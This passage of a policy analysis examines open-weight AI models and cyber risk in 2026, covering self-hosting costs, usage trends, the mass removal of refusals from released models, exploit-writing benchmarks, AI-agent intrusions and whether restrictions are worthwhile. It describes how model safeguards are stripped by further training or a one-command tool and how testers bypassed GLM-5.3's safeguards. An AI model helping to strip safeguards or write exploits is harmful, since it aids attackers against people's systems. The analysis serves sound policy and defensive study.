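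A model that is cheaper per run may still cost more per successful attack. A hacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. If V4-Pro fails through bad luck, one of those runs might well succeed, but if it lacks a necessary skill, they will probably all stall at about the same place.

Even $85 is little compared with what a ransomware gang hopes to earn, so price alone is unlikely to make serious criminals leave closed models. It could matter, though, to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets at once.

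The advertised prices apply only to users who switch to another host. Running a model privately has different costs, and the biggest is memory.

| Model | Weights, in billions | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 7 | 3.5 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 15.5 GB | Laptop with plenty of memory, or a good graphics card |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | About 120 | About 60 GB | Desktop with a lot of memory |
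| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | 700 | 350 GB | Server |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | About 1,000 | 500 GB | Server |

The memory figures come from simple arithmetic and leave out the extra memory that a long conversation needs. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Someone who already had a server for GLM-5.2 could therefore switch in August to GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking, without buying new hardware.

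CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented server chips at eight bits per weight. At that precision the model takes up 700 gigabytes, which fits on the eight H200 chips that Saxe imagined in an attacker's warehouse. Buying such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Electricity costs far less. Eight H200s at full power draw about 5.6 kilowatts, which comes to roughly $20 a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling.

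Renting a server is more realistic for most people. At a hypothetical price of $30 an hour, a server of this kind would cost $720 a day, about the same as 16 of AISI's runs at GLM-5.2's advertised price. A hacker who needs only two or three runs would pay much more for the privacy of a rented server, but one who can keep it busy might pay little extra or even save money.

Self-hosting also takes some skill, and an amateur could easily run a strong model badly without noticing. CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check its setup, and found that the model's mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

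Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. Dangerous capabilities would therefore first reach people who can get a server, and later anyone with a good gaming computer. Nobody has shown that this estimate applies to hacking, but if it does and still holds, home computers could run models that match Mythos Preview at hacking by about spring 2027.

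### Who uses open models

Use of open models grew rapidly in 2026, at least among customers who can easily switch models. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from apps to whichever model the developer chooses. The shares for April to July come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and Vercel's next monthly report, and the August shares come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

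| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Open models' share of tokens passed 70% for the first time in October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). The August figures imply that a token from an open model cost about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price of a token on the gateway fell by 23.2% that month. The move to cheaper models probably explains much of the drop.

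Much of the early growth came from personal-assistant apps. In July, DeepSeek's share of the tokens these apps used more than tripled, while Google's fell by more than half. The apps handle a lot of simple requests, and a model several months behind the best is often good enough for those.

Other sources show the same trend but different levels of use. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that open models handled 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify. Large companies have moved more slowly. Databricks, a data company, counts tokens from thousands of businesses, and open models' share of them rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). On Vercel's gateway, about one in eight enterprise customers ran an open model in a live product in June, according to Constellation Research's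 *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

These figures overstate open models' share of all AI use. People join a gateway to compare prices and switch. The figures also leave out everyone who uses the ChatGPT or Claude apps, and businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Tunguz himself thinks open models still handle only a fraction of all AI work.

We can also learn almost nothing about self-hosting from the gateway figures, because a token that passes through Vercel or OpenRouter normally goes to a company that runs the model. Fireworks, one such host, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Its customers no longer go through the model's developer, but they are still within reach of gatekeepers. People who run models on their own machines appear in none of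 these counts, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

The figures also don't measure how much misuse has moved to open models. Fireworks' daily traffic would cover 400,000 runs as long as AISI's, so a gang that made ten such runs there in a day would account for 0.0025% of that traffic.

### Whether closed providers are losing business

Closed providers have lost share, but they are still growing. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue, roughly its latest monthly revenue times twelve, above $65 billion in August 2026. Anthropic added nearly all of that after May 2025, while open models were improving fast. Z.ai, which publishes a leading open model, had revenue of $105 million in all of 2025, according to CAISI. The periods differ, and Z.ai's sales have doubled every year since 2022, but publishing that model has so far earned it very little compared with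 Anthropic's revenue.

Falling shares can hide this growth because the whole market is expanding. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter's data, found that closed models' share of tokens fell from 60% in March to 40% in mid-June, even though they handled more tokens. On Vercel's gateway, closed models' share of spending fell from more than 96% in June to 86% in August. Spending on closed models there would have fallen only if total spending had grown by less than about 12% over those two months, and total spending grew by 27% in June alone.

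The providers may find it harder to protect their profits than their sales. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that good, cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading developers' margins. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that cheaper models had already reduced revenue per token by about 60% since March at OpenRouter, which takes a cut of what its users spend. OpenRouter's total revenue still grew by 29% a month because people bought so many more tokens.

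## What happens to safeguards after the weights are released

People who switch to an open-weight model can still have some safeguards at first. Before releasing an open model, most large developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and a developer can also publish a filter to use with it. After release, the user decides whether to keep these safeguards.

Casper and colleagues call it trivial for anyone running a model to switch off a filter that is separate from the weights. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so protection against tampering can at best make removing them burdensome. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken refusals. Researchers are working on safeguards designed to survive release, which matter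 most for biological weapons.

For now, removing a model's refusals is getting easier. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that it used to take time and deep expertise. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, dates the change to late 2025, when a new free program reduced the work to a single command. People had been publishing about 89 altered models a month on Hugging Face, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month.

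Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always work completely. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that after Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The two studies used different models and prompts, so they don't show that removal has improved. Removing refusals also doesn't add knowledge or skills. The altered model will answer a question about hacking that the original would have declined, but it may answer badly.

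### What 10a Labs counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything that 15 known producers had published. It found 17,727 repositories, the folders where the site stores models and data. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and discard about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original altered models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory to run. Three accounts made 52% of the copies.

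The company also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an altered model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of all the applications. Another 257 were cybersecurity tools, which can help attackers or defenders.

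Nobody checked the classifier's decisions against human judgement, which matters most for the 25% figure. If the classifier caught every malicious application but also labelled one in ten of the others malicious, about a third of the 411 it flagged would be mistakes.

Keyword searches also miss altered models whose descriptions avoid the usual words. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) got around this by tracing how models derive from one another, and found more than 11,000 altered models. 10a Labs' keyword search found a similar number, 11,635 including copies, even though it also covered the months of rapid growth after that paper was published. It therefore probably missed many altered models.

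These figures all count repositories, so they are weak evidence about users or harm. A repository that one person wrote in an afternoon counts as much as one that a criminal gang uses every day. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of likes) between them, or roughly seven each. 10a Labs also left out private servers, direct downloads and the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee.

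Most of the altered models were probably not very capable either. About 41% of the repositories held models with three to eight billion weights, which fit on a laptop and are far weaker than GLM-5.3. But 10a Labs stopped collecting data before GLM-5.2 came out. Stokel-Walker reports that by November 2026, Hugging Face had at least two altered versions of GLM-5.3.

### Applications follow the installer

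Developers created about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth did not simply follow the number of altered models, since it picked up in mid-2025, months before the single-command program set off the surge in those models. 10a Labs links the faster growth to improvements in a popular free installer, which downloads a model from its own catalogue and runs it. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this installer, while 14% mention downloading straight from Hugging Face. Developers used one family of altered models in 499 of the applications, mainly because it is in the installer's catalogue and they can add it with one command.

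The timing fits other explanations too. Open models improved a lot during 2025, and AI coding tools made it easier to write applications of every kind. It would help to know whether ordinary applications using the same installer multiplied just as fast. If they did, the growth involving altered models may only reflect a general growth in applications. Applications may also lag behind new models, and the data stop about four months after the surge in production began.

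Even so, the finding shows that most people who bypass the safeguards do so with a lot of help. Somebody removes the refusals, and somebody else usually compresses the result, since only 24% of the producers also made compressed copies. A repository stores the files, an installer fetches them, and an application makes the model convenient to use. About 110 of the applications connect to the messaging service Telegram, so people can chat with an altered model without running it on their own hardware.

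People who bypass a hosted provider therefore rely on new intermediaries, any of which could refuse to help. Kraakman's conditions apply to these intermediaries too. They would have to be willing to stop misuse and able to recognise it, and there would have to be no easy way for users to get around them.

### Hugging Face's policy and its record

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has archived Hugging Face's content policy in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The archived policy bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas also records that Hugging Face can remove content, suspend accounts and extend its moderation to new types of content as machine learning advances.

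Whether the ban on tools for breaking into systems applies to a model depends on what someone designed it to do. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily mean it is meant for attacking anyone. The developer of one removal program told him that the program merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Novelists and security testers have honest uses for such a model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering altered models to everyone.

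In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3. Other people's models that were advertised for attacks also stayed up, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

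If the company acts only on open advertising, uploaders can avoid trouble by changing the description and keeping the weights. A rule based on how the model behaves would be harder to dodge. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* describes AI models as harder to moderate than static content, because foreseeing their harms takes in-depth analysis. But spotting a model without refusals should be fairly easy, since the company could send it a few hundred harmful requests and count how many it declines. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that already finds abusive image apps on the site automatically. A refusal test would identify altered models, but it couldn't distinguish the novelist's model from the hacker's, because they may well be the same.

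10a Labs found that an application's instructions and functions are a better guide to how people use a model than the model's own page. GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed when it enforces its ban on AI tools for making sexual abuse material and extremist propaganda. Moderators could probably find many of the 411 malicious applications in the same way. But such an application may be only a little code wrapped around someone else's model, and its author can rewrite it quickly with an AI coding tool.

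### A few accounts and many copies

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers of altered models, and 61% of them had published only one, so pursuing them all would be slow. Three accounts, however, are behind 52% of the compressed copies. Closing those accounts would remove 4,205 copies at once, but also a lot of harmless material, since one of them has converted more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary. Hugging Face could avoid this by removing altered models one by one, though that takes more effort.

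Copying makes any such removal less effective. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one producer's 192 models have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's have fewer than two each. People copy the models they want to use, so the most popular altered models are the hardest to remove.

Suppose a popular model exists in ten places, and moderators have a 90% chance of finding and removing each copy. If those chances are independent, moderators have only about a 35% chance of removing all ten, and a user needs just one copy to run the model.

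Something like this may already have happened. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says the models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many of the 936 are still findable, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. A follow-up could measure the value of removal better than another count of repositories would, by checking whether each missing model can still be found, how long a newcomer takes to find it, and whether the applications that relied on it still install.

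Users also move model files between sites. They uploaded about 5,000 models that generate images of real people to Hugging Face after another site banned such models, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Taking down every altered copy would still leave the developer's original available. As long as people can download GLM-5.3 as Z.ai published it, they can remove its refusals again. After a takedown, a user therefore has to do no more than find another altered copy or repeat the alteration, which for a small model can take one command on a home computer.

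Repeating the work on GLM-5.3 is harder because the model is too large for a home computer, so someone has to pay for a server and know how to use it. Fewer sites are probably willing to host such large files for free. Repositories may therefore have more influence over the largest open models than over small ones. The largest models are also the most useful to a serious attacker, and there are far fewer of them, so it would make sense for Hugging Face to check them first.

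### Nvidia and the software for running models

In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the chip company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a site with more than 18 million users and 3 million models. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* gives a base price of $11.9 billion, plus about $1 billion to retain employees, and reports that the sale is expected to close in the first half of 2027.

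The purchase includes more than Hugging Face's website. Lee and colleagues show that Hugging Face, which already employs llama.cpp's founding team, also contributed the script that converts models into a form llama.cpp can load and the feature that downloads them directly from the site. Nvidia takes 80–90% of the revenue from AI chips, and by 2026 it made about half the changes to a part of llama.cpp that is supposed to serve every maker's graphics cards equally. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) also describes the company as tightening its control over the software and tools behind AI.

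Lee and colleagues are concerned about who controls open AI, and they don't discuss misuse. But the concentration they object to would help a government that wanted altered models removed from the main repository, because it could deal with one large company instead of many hobbyists. Lee and colleagues want policymakers to keep the software for running models portable, interoperable and independently governed. This would protect users from a domineering distributor, but it would also help them leave one that had begun to refuse harmful uploads.

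It is unclear whether Nvidia would want to refuse altered models. It sells more chips when people run more models, whatever the purpose. Hugging Face's business has also depended on rival companies trusting its neutrality, and Lee and colleagues report that it once turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having a single dominant investor. Huang promises to support open models "from every model builder" and lists safety among the things Nvidia can improve, but does not mention altered models.

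Fear of regulation might instead lead Nvidia to remove the most notorious altered models, to keep governments from imposing broader rules. According to The Energy Mag, Nvidia warned that government restrictions on open-source AI and Chinese models are a risk to its business. Restricting Chinese models would affect many lawful users as well as the supply of altered models. 10a Labs traces 38% of the repositories it found to Chinese models, and the share among new repositories has been around half since the spring of 2025, apparently because Alibaba's Qwen models are so widely available.

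The program that runs the model is a poor place for a safeguard. The licence of llama.cpp, one such program, lets anyone copy and change it, so if the maintainers made it reject altered models, someone would soon publish a version without the check. Outsiders rebuilt Gnutella, which was harder because America Online had never given them the code.

An installer's catalogue is more likely to work as a safeguard, because many developers seem to use whatever model is easiest to add. If the installer dropped the model family behind those 499 applications, existing copies would keep working, but new users would have to find the model elsewhere and point the application to it. This would hardly slow down a competent hacker, but it might stop some people who were only mildly interested.

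### Hosts that sell models without refusals

Some people pay a company to run altered models for them instead of installing the models themselves. 10a Labs describes a host that offers 144 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and others it sells as uncensored. The host commissioned one of the uncensored models from a prolific maker of altered models, and reports that it refuses only 2.2% of requests in a test. One uncensored model costs $0.20 per million input tokens, a fiftieth of what Anthropic charges for the much stronger Fable 5. On GitHub, 77 projects use the host's API or the model it commissioned, including at least one imitation of a well-known criminal chatbot.

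A host like this could look for misuse, but it has little reason to, because the lack of refusals is part of what it sells. In Kraakman's terms, the law has the most to add in such a case. The host is a business that bills customers, so a court can fine it and a payment company can stop processing its payments.

Pressure on hosts would matter most for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. The hosts' customers could still rent a server, but that would be more trouble. For smaller models, closing a host may come too late. The model this host commissioned has 24 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, and other people have already made 73 compressed copies of it.

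## Cyberattacks: restricted models and open rivals

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI warns against treating these as one skill when judging AI models. By mid-2026 open-weight models were useful for finding flaws, but only a few closed models could often turn a flaw into a complete exploit. Anthropic withheld the first of those models from the public, and an open rival caught up with it in less than five months.

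### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. Instead, it gave the model to vetted defenders through a new programme, Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

The best reason for holding back Mythos Preview was its skill at writing exploits. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Epoch AI's hacking index also puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with an error range of three to thirteen months.

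Mythos Preview was less clearly ahead at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could find many of the same bugs without Mythos Preview. So the restriction probably limited attackers' access to exploits more than their knowledge of where the flaws were.

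The US government then restricted access more than Anthropic had. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export controls led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* dates Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 to 13 June, while CAISI (2026) dates the open weights to 16 June. Either way, anyone could download a strong Chinese model while American defenders could not use the best American one.

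Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, describes GLM-5.2 as roughly equal to one of America's most restricted models at finding flaws, and as what US export controls exist to prevent. The June order covered only Anthropic's models, so it could not have prevented this. But GLM-5.2 was no substitute for Mythos 5 at writing exploits. CAISI rated it about equal in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which had produced two Firefox exploits.

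On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model capable enough to warrant holding back its weights for two weeks of safety work, and in the meantime gave access only to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

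Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the weights when somebody downloads them. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

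GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai got from one to the other in about two months through further training alone, so anyone watching only for bigger base models would have had no warning.

### How well open models write exploits

ExploitBench, the test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome, gives partial credit. Epoch AI explains that each exploit has 16 steps, and a model's score is the average share of steps it reaches. A model can therefore score fairly well without finishing any exploit.

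Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, seems to be such a case. CAISI scored it at 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the US and UK institutes tested it on 41 tasks, it completed no exploits, while the leading closed models averaged 20. Kimi K3 might save an expert some work, but someone who can't write exploits would still be stuck.

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference could easily be chance. Both models failed more than 85% of the time, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one attempt to work. Repeated attempts will probably still fail on some flaws. In an earlier Anthropic test on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview could fully exploit only 21 of the 41 flaws.

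The newest closed models remained ahead. eWeek gives ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

Writing an exploit is also only part of an attack. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but never finished the other ten. AISI found the same weakness in earlier open models.

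Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past them 64% to 100% of the time, and the same methods never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison slightly overstates Claude's resistance, because outside experts have got past its safeguards with several days of work. The comparison also matters less for a downloaded model, since whoever runs GLM-5.3 can remove its refusals altogether. The weak safeguards mostly help people who use the model through a host and can't alter it.

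Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to competing models and would gain if governments restricted open weights or businesses came to see them as dangerous. OpenAI has the same interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement. Z.ai also has a commercial interest, since warning that its model is almost too dangerous to release is good advertising.

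But testers with nothing to sell broadly agree with Anthropic about what GLM-5.3 can do. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, twelve days before their own, that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The Firefox attacks by Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI also support Anthropic's view of the model's abilities. Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 significantly strengthens malicious hackers is harder to check, because it depends on whether they use it.

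### Attacks involving open models

The best-known case is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, which Dream, an Israeli AI company, discovered and described in an August report. According to Dream's figures, cited in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it is the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government.

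Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave a less dramatic account. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), the ministry said that hackers had combined conventional methods with AI agents such as OpenClaw, and that the affected agencies had "handled" the incident. The ministry may have wanted to minimize an embarrassing breach, and Dream may have wanted to exaggerate it because it sells AI. Experts suspect hackers from China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm this.

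It is also unclear how much the attack depended on open weights. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes the system as fully open source and says that eight AI models put it together. According to the first article, Dream says the hackers built the system from open-source agents. Such an agent is a program that gives a model instructions and carries out the model's decisions. The program can be free for anyone to copy while the model runs on a provider's servers, where the provider could have stopped the hackers from using it. If all eight models were open-weight and the hackers ran them privately, no provider could have refused them.

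The same uncertainty affects a later attack. Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group, Storm-0940, for a breach at the software company ConnectWise, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary that no person checked before publication. The group used ARTEX, an open framework for AI-driven security testing, to make about 2,900 login attempts a minute on Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In some cases it gained privileged access in under three hours. Ordinary software has long been able to try passwords at that rate, so the AI probably helped by deciding what to do next.

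Other AI-assisted attacks came to light that month. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations using AI agents whose actions were approved by people. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker took full control of 25 servers. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, presents October's incidents as a sign that AI has given attackers an edge.

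That may be true even if open weights have little to do with it. To count an attack as safety lost by bypassing gatekeepers, an investigator would need to know which model the attackers used, who ran it, and whether a hosted provider would have stopped them. The hosted models that the OALABS hacker used hardly ever stopped the hacker.

### Whether attackers have switched

Hackers were interested in switching. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, pointed out that criminals who had been paying other criminals for malicious chatbots or stolen API keys could now build their own tools. Open weights can therefore let hackers bypass black-market sellers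 as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Hackers' interest doesn't show that many of them succeeded. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found in real attacks wasn't very good, and that hackers wanted to use AI on a large scale but weren't yet skilled enough to do it. A commenter on Saxe's article was surprised that hackers hadn't taken up DeepSeek's V4 models as they had Claude Code, and suspected that large models were still hard to run privately and that third-party hosts might be watching.

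There is little public evidence that hackers are moving to self-hosted models. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. Cisco Talos had also found that hackers were still using mostly closed models.

The public record would be thin even if a fair number of attackers had moved to open models. Without a provider's logs, investigators usually have to find the attacker's own server to learn what ran on it. If they identify the model in one attack out of ten, there would be a 12% chance that they had not identified it in any of 20 serious attacks with GLM-5.3, and about a 0.5% chance for 50 attacks. The lack of identified cases up to October is therefore decent evidence against a huge wave of attacks that investigators had finished examining, but weak evidence against a few dozen.

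The evidence is weaker still because it was gathered only 39 days after the release. Hackers needed time to set the model up, and victims often take weeks or months to notice a break-in. A mid-2027 count of which models investigators found on attackers' servers would be far more informative.

### Is it worth restricting the models?

Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He was writing after the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. He expects that everybody will eventually be able to run something as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into tightening security in their own systems and in companies.

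Saxe objects instead that the restrictions kept the best models from the people who most needed them. He wants corporate security teams and security product companies to have these models, even if some attackers also get access. He thinks shutting down Mythos 5 in June made this worse, because defenders lost a closely monitored model just as attackers gained one that nobody monitors.

Anthropic agrees that the ability to write exploits will spread, and said so when it announced Mythos Preview. It argues that restricting the model lets defenders repair a lot of software in the months before attackers get something similar. AISI also sees the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Nobody in this dispute expects restrictions to keep this ability from attackers permanently, and they mostly disagree about whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile.

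Uren's newsletter contains a good argument that temporary restrictions on AI models can be worthwhile. In the same issue, he describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against criminal hacking services. Police disrupted a service called Bumblebee in May 2024, and it was back by October. Two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. Uren doesn't think the police wasted their time, because the criminals had to spend effort rebuilding and came to trust each other less. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. If temporarily disrupting criminal services is worthwhile, a restriction on AI models isn't futile just because it is temporary.

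The analogy has limits. Police can go after the same gang again, as they did with Bumblebee, but nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3. Police action also does little harm to bystanders, while restricting a model hampers defenders. Project Glasswing reduced that harm by giving vetted defenders access. The June order did nothing to reduce it and had no clear benefit, because other models could reproduce the exploit that had prompted the order.

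Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends the bolder claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more incidents but no sudden catastrophe, and in early October he pointed out that little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3 came out. The warnings of disaster were testable predictions, and they seemed to be failing.

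A burst of serious flaws and break-ins, which commentators called "Black October", followed two weeks later. Lambert still largely stands by his claim, but says he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He now thinks "fine" understates how expensive and turbulent the period ahead will be for anyone who wasn't expecting it. He also sees some of October's news as a sign that defences were working, because people were finding dangerous flaws and building fixes.

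Even with October included, Lambert's comparison has a problem because defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to repair software before GLM-5.3 came out. If little happened afterwards, those repairs may have been part of the reason. A quiet September doesn't show what attackers would have done with the same ability in April, when the flaws Glasswing found had not yet been fixed.

### What the head start was worth

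Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai's two-week delay ended on about 28 August. Defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had a little over 20 weeks with the model before attackers could download a similar one.

They used the time to find flaws, and Anthropic counts more than 10,000. Epoch AI found that the number of officially recorded flaws rated high or critical in software from 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and other leading models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

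Some of this might have happened without Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million in free use, and Epoch AI suggests that older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. If the money made the difference, restricting Mythos Preview did little to help defenders find flaws, but it would still have helped keep attackers from turning those flaws into exploits while they were being repaired.

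The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of how many computers are safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers could exploit 1,000 flaws with GLM-5.3. Defenders find 600 of them during the head start, developers fix 480 of those, and each fix reaches 70% of the machines that need it.

| Situation on an average machine when the open model arrives | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The fix is installed | 336 |
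| A fix exists, but the machine doesn't have it | 144 |
| Defenders know of the flaw, but no fix exists | 120 |
| Defenders haven't found the flaw | 400 |

The head start has removed about a third of the danger. If fixes reached 90% of machines instead of 70%, the number repaired would rise from 336 to 432. To get the same improvement without wider patching, defenders would have to find about 770 flaws instead of 600.

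The 144 flaws in the second row may be the worst, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox's developers put each repair into the browser's public code before users receive the update. Ament and colleagues showed that in that interval GLM-5.3, an open model, turned repairs into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Even users who install every update on the day it comes out are exposed for a while.

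Lambert points out that a Firefox exploit isn't a complete attack, since the attacker still has to reach a victim and then do something profitable. But the price is low enough for criminals to repeat the work for each new release. Browsers are fairly easy to defend because they normally update themselves, but companies often test updates before installing them on servers, and some equipment never gets updated. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months.

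This also means that finding thousands of flaws can do some harm if the fixes arrive slowly. Users had more than three months to install a fix that Glasswing's members published in May before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, but a fix published now gives attackers with GLM-5.3 a clue to the flaw on the same day. The head start therefore helped most with flaws that defenders found and repaired early. Developers now have a stronger reason to deliver fixes sooner after writing them, or to keep them private until the update is ready.

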